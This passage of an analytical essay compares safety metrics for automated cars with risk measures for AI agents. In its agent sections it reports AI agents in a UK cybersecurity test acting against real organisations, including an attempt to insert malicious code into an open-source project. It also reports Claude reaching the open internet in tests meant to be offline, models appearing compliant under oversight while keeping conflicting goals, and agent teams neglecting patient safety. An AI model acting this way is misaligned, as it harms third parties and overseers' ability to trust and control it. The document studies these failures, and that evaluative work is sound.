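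These goals conflict by design, so the agents had to choose how far to favour safety over cost. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and catching 95% of them means treating at least 27. Each treated patient costs $4,000 and each of the others costs $500, so the average cost is at least $1,445 per patient.

With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the team's programs caught sepsis about 59 percentage points less often than the single agent's, a gap of 16 or 17 of the 28 patients. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and 5 points or less with the remaining two. In a second job, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. So neither a test of one agent nor a test of the team on a different job predicts how a team of copies will behave.

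Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to somebody else. Team members kept to their own part of the program. They were less likely than a single agent to run the whole program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to fix it when they did notice. Across all five models, the single agent's advantage was 24 points, but it fell to 4 points after the researchers controlled for whether anyone in a run had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it. The same explanation worked less well for the news recommender.

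A reviewer scoring each step would have found little to object to, because writing one part of a program as instructed is a low-risk action. Narayanan and Nagaraj's dependency graph would not have helped either, since it adds a penalty only after some agent has failed its own test. The most reliable fix was to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program and to provide a written safety specification. The study covers only Claude models and a few artificial jobs, so the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown.

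### One try and many

An agent's average success rate over single tries can hide inconsistency, much as NAVSIM's average over scenes hides collisions. Suppose two agents each succeed in 98% of attempts. One fails only on the same 2 tasks out of 100, every time, and the other fails at random. Over ten attempts at every task, the first agent gets 98 tasks right every time and the second only about 82, because 0.98¹⁰ is 0.82. Their owner could avoid giving the first agent those two tasks, but would have to check everything the second one did.

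*Humanity's First Exam* (2026) measures how reliably models answer questions that people find easy. It requires a correct answer on every try and on close variants of the question, whereas many tests require only one correct answer in several tries. A model that has a 90% chance of answering a question correctly on each independent try has a better than 99.99% chance of getting at least one of five tries right, but only a 59% chance of getting all five right. The benchmark does not measure risk, because its questions are not agent tasks and a wrong answer harms nobody.

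Risk tests need repeated runs for the same reason. An agent that deletes files without asking for confirmation in one run out of 50 looks careful in most tests. Srinivasan and colleagues ran most of their set-ups about 30 times and reported the worst tenth of runs as well as the average, which is better than reporting one run. Even so, there is a 55% chance that 30 runs will miss a failure that occurs once in 50.

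### What a model says and what it does

A driving measure computed from the car's own perception inherits any errors in that perception, as in the Tempe crash. A score based on a model's descriptions of its own actions has a similar weakness, because the descriptions may not match what the model does.

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute discovered that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people and organisations. The institute had run the test 122 times with seven models, with internet access on and misuse filters off. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the institute found 19 such actions in 10 of the runs. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* attributes 17 of them to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The most serious was an attempt to insert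 malicious code into an open-source project. The project's developer rejected the code, and the institute found no resulting harm, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

A model's own account of its reasons may not reveal such behaviour. Narayanan and Nagaraj cite research in which a model's written reasoning left out things that had influenced its answer, so they treat a change in that reasoning as grounds for a review, not proof of what the agent is doing. Satta Chiris and Mishra cite a study in which models appeared to comply under oversight while keeping conflicting goals.

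This matters for schemes like AURA, in which an agent can use a language model to rate its own next action. The rating might be accurate, and a separate program could use it to block the action, but a high risk rating doesn't show that the agent would have held back on its own. Similarly, a good score on a questionnaire about harmful actions is weak evidence of how an agent will act. The institute's test conditions were unusually permissive, so the share of runs with attacks is a poor guide to how often attacks would occur in ordinary use. But the runs recorded what the agents did, which is a better basis for a score than a model's self-reports.

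### AI models as raters

AURA gets its ratings from a language model, and researchers use such models as judges because nobody can read thousands of long transcripts. Satta Chiris and Mishra themselves conclude that language models alone cannot assess risk reliably in most contexts, because the models invent facts, are weak at multi-step reasoning and give different answers to questions that mean the same thing. They propose asking a person when the ratings are uncertain, which helps only if the wrong ratings are among the uncertain ones.

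In the study of agent teams, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the sepsis program, noticed harm or tried to fix it. Before it began, it was given the program's final results, including how many patients the program missed. Srinivasan and colleagues told it not to reason backwards from the outcome and to quote evidence for every finding. But a judge that knows a run ended badly may still read the transcript differently, which could make diffusion of responsibility seem to explain more of the gap than it does.

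In a third experiment, agents wrote consulting proposals, and the same model scored the ethics of each proposal five times on a scale from 1 to 7. Repeated scoring averages out random variation but not a consistent bias in the judge. Here, the judge and the agents were all Claude models, and the scoring guide was based on Anthropic's own principles for Claude.

Human raters are not a dependable standard either. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), a paper on grading exams, cites a study in which 28 people marked programming work with a shared marking guide. Their agreement with each other was close to zero, and they were inconsistent when they marked the same work again. The result of comparing an AI judge with one human rater may therefore depend more on the rater than on the judge.

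A better check is to compare ratings with events. In *EvoRiskBench*, Kuang, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran 450 simulated attacks on each of nine combinations of a model and the software that connects it to tools. An AI judge gave each run a harm score, and the researchers separately checked system records to see whether the attack had leaked data, changed a file or had some other intended effect. Against the worst combination, 308 of the 450 attacks (68.4%) succeeded, a figure that doesn't depend on the judge's opinion.

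Kuang and colleagues also asked 20 people to sort 11 scenarios by how the attack got in and what it did. Agreement was 0.90 on how it got in and 0.72 on what it did, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. People can evidently agree on what kind of harm occurred, but the experiment did not test whether they, or an AI judge, agree on how bad it was.

### Where the comparison with driving fails

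TTC is measured in seconds, and two engineers with good instruments will get the same value from the same encounter. An AURA score of 58 has no unit, and a leaked medical record, a deleted database and a mistaken payment have no physical quantity in common. Money comes closest to a common measure, but someone first has to put a price on the medical record.

Physics also helps to set thresholds for cars. Regulation 157's limit for cut-ins is calculated from a braking rate and a delay, so a critic can dispute either value and recalculate the limit. AURA's threshold of 60 has no comparable basis, and neither does the 28.5-point threshold for Tier 1, which is three-quarters of the highest possible score.

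There are also far fewer records of harm for agents than for driving, and the known incidents come from very different settings. Researchers can compare driving measures with thousands of crashes, and Waymo can count injuries over 271 million miles. It isn't clear what unit should replace miles for agents. If two agents do the same job and cause the same damage, one that takes 100 small steps will have a lower rate of harm per action than one that takes 10 large ones. The record also goes out of date quickly. Narayanan and Nagaraj would suspend and retest an agent whenever the supplier of its model releases a new version.

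Testers of agents can reset a computer and repeat the same situation as often as they like. Kuang and colleagues gave all nine combinations the same attacks, which nobody could do with near-crashes on a public road. But they had refined those attacks in trial runs to make them work, so 68.4% is not the chance that an agent in an ordinary office will fall for one. Repetition can show which of two agents resists a given attack better, but not how often that attack will occur.

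That frequency depends partly on an adversary. Other drivers make mistakes, but they rarely study a car's software to find its weaknesses. In Du and colleagues' telecom tests, fixed attacks succeeded against RATION 6.4% of the time, and two kinds of attack adapted to it succeeded 12.0% and 15.7% of the time. Extreme value theory also can't be used to estimate harm from near misses when an attacker learns from failed attempts, because the method works only if the process that produces the near misses stays much the same.

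### Putting cases in order for review

A score can be useful even if its unit is meaningless, because a reviewer with limited time only needs to know which cases to read first. Zhang and colleagues' test on the new attack type included 450 calls, of which 164 were dangerous. A security team with time to check a tenth of them, or 45, would find about 16 dangerous calls by picking at random, about 19 by using the best existing scanner, and 25 by using the combined score. On familiar requests, the combined score finds 9, compared with about 8 at random, and the simpler capability score does just as well.

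Finding 25 dangerous calls instead of 16 is useful, but another 139 remain among the 405 calls that nobody reads, so the team can't assume that a call with a low score is safe. Zhang and colleagues likewise recommend their method for deciding what to examine, not as a replacement for screening tools beforehand.

Anthropic used a similar approach on a much larger scale after four incidents in which Claude reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be offline. A simple search for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts, too many for a human team to read, and Claude then reviewed them. The review found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

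Finding all four incidents is only weak evidence that the review catches most of them. A review that misses half of all such incidents would still find all four one time in 16, and these four were alike because they all came from tests built by the same partner. People could check the review separately by reading a random sample of the transcripts it passed as harmless. If they read 300 and found nothing wrong, the share of missed incidents among the rest would probably be below 1%, but among 9.2 million transcripts that could still mean tens of thousands of missed incidents.

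## Keeping several measures apart

Besides ranking cases for review, a single score suits decisions with only two outcomes, such as whether an automatic brake should act or whether a regulator should approve a car. Cars are also hard to compare on a list of separate measures. If two equally good cars differ at random on five unrelated measures, one beats the other on all five in only one of 16 comparisons on average. In the rest, somebody has to decide which measures matter more. With a composite score, that decision is made in advance and is the same for every car.

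### Decisions without a score

A rule for deciding whether to act can use several measures without combining them into one score. In the earlier example of two pairs of cars with a time-to-collision (TTC) of 2 seconds, the slow follower needed to brake at 1.25 m/s² and the fast one at 7.5 m/s². No TTC threshold can separate them, but a brake that acts when TTC is below 1 second or the required deceleration is above 5 m/s² would act only for the fast follower. This rule gives one yes-or-no answer, and nobody has to decide how many seconds of TTC make up for a given amount of braking. A similar rule would send AURA's database deletion to a person because it is irreversible, whatever its average score.

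To choose among several paths, a planner needs only a ranking, not a measure of how much better one path is than another. Some other uses do need a number, because insurers charge premiums in money and most training methods adjust software to raise a single reward.

Approving an automated car doesn't require reducing its safety to a single number. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) list six criteria that the car should meet together. It should cause less harm than human drivers in comparable conditions, avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable people, and not drive negligently. It should also follow industry safety standards, satisfy regulators on specific hazards, and address ethical concerns. They imagine a fleet that halves road deaths, but whose every victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. This fleet would pass a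 test based on total deaths but would not meet all six criteria. In an interview with Autonomous Vehicle International, Koopman said that acceptability comes first and optimisation afterwards.

Koopman and Widen also describe a real case in which the total looked good but a separate comparison did not. A 2023 analysis by Goodall estimated that early adopters of an automation feature crashed 11% more often with it on than with it off. The cars were still said to be much safer than the average American vehicle, which lacked their other safety equipment. If that equipment cut 100 crashes to 70 and the automation then raised them to 78, the automated car would have 22% fewer crashes than the average vehicle, but its owner would be even safer driving it by hand.

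### Matching the measure to the encounter

The simplest way to use several measures is to pick a suitable one for each situation. Salah and colleagues conclude in their November 2026 review that no surrogate measure is valid in every situation. They sort the common measures by the encounters each one suits and by when an analyst can know its value.

| Measure | Suitable encounters | Value available |
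|---|---|---|
| TTC along one line | Following on a straight road | During the encounter |
| Modified TTC | Stop-and-go traffic | During the encounter |
| Two-dimensional TTC | Crossing, turning and changing lanes | During the encounter |
| Gap time (predicted separation) | Left turns across oncoming traffic | During the encounter |
| Post-encroachment time (PET) | Crossing paths, including pedestrians' | Afterwards |

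Salah and colleagues cite research from 2024 in which one-dimensional values differed from higher-dimensional ones by roughly 20% even in close encounters, where the time to collision (TTC) was below 1.5 seconds.

They propose four quantities for controlling traffic: how many road users are exposed, how near a collision is, how severe it would be, and how long the danger has lasted. They keep the four apart because each needs a different response. An imminent collision needs an immediate warning, while persistent danger needs a change to the traffic signals in the next cycle. The information also arrives at different times. A PET is available too late for a warning, but a run of short PETs can still show that a crossing has a lasting problem.

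The reasoning is sound, but the evidence for the scheme is thin. The review is a narrative synthesis of 56 sources that does not formally appraise their quality, and Salah and colleagues say the control studies they discuss do not validate the four-part list.

Matching measures to types of encounter also requires software to classify each encounter, which is hardest when the type is changing. During a cut-in, a car in the next lane becomes the car ahead within a second or two, so the system has to switch measures just when it may need to brake. The system could avoid the switch by computing every measure and reacting to the worst result, but this would add false alarms. Each type of encounter also needs its own threshold.

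### Rules in order of priority

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe a method that they used on self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy. Each rule is a function that measures how badly a path breaks it, with zero for full compliance. A rulebook arranges the rules by priority. Path x is at least as good as path y if, wherever x breaks a rule by more, y breaks some higher-ranked rule by more:

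$$x\lesssim y\iff \text{for every } r \text{ with } r(x)>r(y),\ \text{there is an } r'>r \text{ with } r'(x)<r'(y).$$

In this example, adapted from one of theirs, an obstacle blocks part of a lane and the car has three options. A 1 means the manoeuvre breaks the rule.

| | Get past the obstacle | Keep clear of it | Stay in lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop behind it | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Squeeze past | 0 | 1 | 0 |
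| Cross the lane line | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If getting past has the highest priority and clearance and lane keeping are not ranked against each other, stopping is the worst option, but the rulebook doesn't determine whether the car should squeeze past or cross the line. Ranking clearance above lane keeping makes the car cross the line, and the opposite ranking makes it squeeze past. A critic can dispute that ranking without knowing any weights.

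The right order isn't always obvious, though. In one experiment, Censi and colleagues made the planner respond as if two vehicles had appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it could not avoid a crash. When all collisions were ranked equally, it swerved into the opposite lane, where the longer path gave it more room to slow down. When avoiding at-fault collisions took priority, it stayed in its lane and collided at a higher speed with the vehicle coming the wrong way. Under strict priority, the planner will choose a blameless crash of any severity over even a slight one that would be the car's fault.

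### Debreu's result

No score can reproduce strict priority when the quantities are continuous, as the economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954. To prove this, let x be the energy of a collision, where less is better. Lane keeping only breaks ties between paths with equal x, with y = 0 if the car stays in its lane and y = 1 if it leaves. Suppose some function U gives every better path a higher value.

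1. At any energy x, staying in the lane is better, so U(x, 0) is greater than U(x, 1). Between these two values lies an interval, which must contain a rational number, that is, a fraction of whole numbers.
2. If x is less than x′, the path with energy x is better even if it leaves the lane, so U(x, 1) is greater than U(x′, 0). The interval for x therefore lies entirely above the interval for x′.
3. Since no two intervals overlap, every energy has a rational number of its own. But the possible energies are uncountable, meaning that no endless list could include them all, whereas such a list can include every rational number. There aren't enough rational numbers, so U cannot exist.

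The proof also covers two continuous quantities, since it needs only two values of the lower-ranked one. The planner can still rank the paths by comparing energies first and considering the lane only when the energies are equal.

A single number can rank the paths correctly when there are finitely many grades. If lane departure has 100 grades, numbered 0 to 99, then 100 times the energy grade plus the lane grade puts every path in the right order, with lower numbers better. Computers store quantities with finite precision, so the theorem is less of an obstacle in practice than it sounds.

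*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) uses this workaround with pass/fail grades. It gives each rule a weight of 2ᵐ, where m is the number of rules below it, and adds up the weights of the broken rules. For four rules in strict order, the weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1, so breaking the top rule adds more to the total than breaking the other three together, which adds 7.

But the priority holds only within one drive. A car that breaks the top rule, against collisions, in one drive out of ten averages 0.8. A car that never collides but breaks the next rule in three drives out of ten averages 1.2, which looks worse. Averaging brings back the trade-off that the weights were meant to prevent, as it does for NAVSIM's gates.

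Strict priority can also give too much weight to small differences. If one path has a collision risk of 0.50 in a million and another has 0.51, a planner that always puts collision risk first takes the former even if it adds an hour to the journey, and the difference may be only measurement error. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) sets a threshold for each rule and counts only the excess. With a threshold of one in a million, both paths pass and the planner uses the next rule to choose between them. A rule about TTC ranked above progress would likewise break NAVSIM's 7/12 tie in favour of the stationary car, but a moving car that also passed the TTC check would rank above both. The method requires a threshold for every rule but does not determine what it should be.

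### Nineteen rules in a simulator

Chang and colleagues offer the best evidence that separate rules can reveal differences that a single score hides. They wrote 19 rules on matters such as collisions, clearance, speed and comfort, and tested two driving programs in 227 simulated scenarios, with 30 variations of each. One program followed a set path, and the other had learned to drive by trial and error.

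In one scenario, the automated car goes straight through a junction while an oncoming car turns left. In one variation, the automated car fails to yield and crashes. In another, it avoids the crash by swerving off the drivable area and onto the wrong side of the road. A collision count would record the swerve as a success. NAVSIM's drivable-area gate would detect the swerve, but would give it a score of zero, the same as the crash.

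The total scores also leave out a difference. In ordinary scenarios without pedestrians, the two programs' average scores were nearly equal, at 0.127 and 0.134 on a scale where 1 means that the car broke every rule. But the path-following program broke no rules in 23% of runs, compared with only 3% for the trained one.

A search algorithm steered the tests towards failures, so these rates don't apply to normal driving. Across the tests, between 77% and 99% of runs broke at least one of the many rules being monitored, so an alarm triggered by any violation would sound in most runs.

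To check the order of the rules, Chang and colleagues compared the rulebook's rankings with people's preferences between pairs of driving paths in 92 scenarios. The rankings matched the majority preference on about 81% of pairs, nearly as often as the typical individual rater, who matched it on about 84%. In one disagreement, pedestrians were walking close to the car. The rulebook ranked swerving to give them more room above holding course, while most people preferred that the car hold its course.

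Small changes in wording also mattered. When Chang and colleagues required only the centre of the car, instead of the whole car, to be on the correct side of the road, 69 preferences changed and a different rule decided the result in 171 comparisons.

Someone also has to choose the order of the rules. Nineteen rules can be ordered in more than 10³⁵ ways, counting orders that leave some pairs unranked. Chang and colleagues therefore sort the rules into seven groups, which can be ranked from top to bottom in 5,040 ways. Censi and colleagues had about 15 rules in use and estimated that fully covering driving in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including a rule against scaring farm animals. They allow weighted sums of rules with equal rank, so someone may still have to choose weights within a group. They also argue that the public, not engineers, should settle the priorities that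 concern safety and liability.

### Trade-offs without weights

Some comparisons need neither weights nor priorities. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The options that no other option dominates form the Pareto set.

For example, among the five track-tested cars that Singh and colleagues compared, car 1 dominates all the others on the four measures reported earlier. Car 4 dominates cars 5 and 7. Neither car 4 nor car 6 dominates the other, because car 4 had no collisions and a lower estimated risk, while car 6 spent less time at a short TTC and had fewer flagged moments. A buyer can therefore see, without weighting the measures, that car 1 is preferable and that the choice between cars 4 and 6 depends on judgement.

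This works less well with many options or many measures. In *Learning the Pareto Space of Multi-Objective Autonomous Driving*, Elayan and Kontar (2026) scored moments of real automated driving in Washington, D.C., for safety, efficiency and interaction (smooth driving). Only 43 moments, or 0.23%, were undominated. The researchers take this as a sign that cars rarely do well on all three at once.

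The figure doesn't support that conclusion. It implies about 18,700 moments in total. If all three scores were independent random numbers, the expected size of the Pareto set would be

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\left(\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac1k\right)^2+\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac1{k^2}\right]\approx 55\quad\text{for } n=18{,}700.$$

So 43 is about what chance alone would produce. The undominated moments also had higher average scores (0.92 against 0.76 for safety), but the way they were selected makes that likely in any data.

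These moments were also not alternatives that one driver could choose between, because some came from left turns at city junctions and others from a motorway, mostly in a single lane. The comparison also reintroduced weights, since efficiency and interaction are each an equal average of two measures. The efficiency score improves as the gap to the car ahead shrinks, so a tailgating car could enter the Pareto set despite a poor safety score. Excluding it would require a minimum standard for safety, which is another threshold.

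### Claims that a number can contradict

UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, uses numbers to test an argument rather than to rank cars. The manufacturer attaches safety performance indicators to some of the claims in its safety case. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an indicator as a measured quantity with a threshold that tests a claim. If a camera misses 1% of pedestrians, that figure can't test a claim until the safety case specifies how many misses the other sensors can make up for. The threshold can also be the boundary of a safety envelope, so the measurement need not be a single number.

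A breach means that the claim is false and the argument needs repair. The car doesn't have to brake in response, and often nobody could detect the breach from one car's data. Suppose the safety case allows one incident of some type per 100 million kilometres. A fleet exactly at this limit has a 39% chance of at least one incident in 50 million kilometres, so one incident is no cause for alarm. The chance of three or more is only 1.4%, so three incidents would justify an investigation.

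The method could catch failures that no trajectory measure registers. A claim that cars stay stopped for school buses would have failed at the first known violation, but only if somebody had written the claim down and the fleet could detect violations, which is a lot to require. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, point out that a claim can be false while its indicator stays within bounds, and that a large safety case has too many claims to monitor them all.

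Ratiu and colleagues propose monitoring the indicators themselves. If a crash happens without an earlier breach of any lower-level indicator, the set has a gap. If the same indicator is breached again before engineers have explained the first breach, they are falling behind. False alarms make this more likely. A company with 200 indicators, each of which gives one false breach every 100 weeks, has to investigate two a week on average. The researchers had not yet tried their proposal on a fleet, so the case for it rests on reasoning rather than on failures it has found.

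Several measures also give a company more figures to choose from. The maker of car 7 could advertise that the car's estimated risk was lower than that of cars 5 and 6, and leave out that it had the highest collision rate of the five. Committing to a list of measures before the tests and publishing all the results would prevent this. UL 4600 ties each indicator to a claim, which makes it harder to drop an indicator quietly after a bad result. But according to UL's *Intent and key principles*, the standard sets no pass/fail criteria for safety, so the manufacturer can still choose a lenient threshold.
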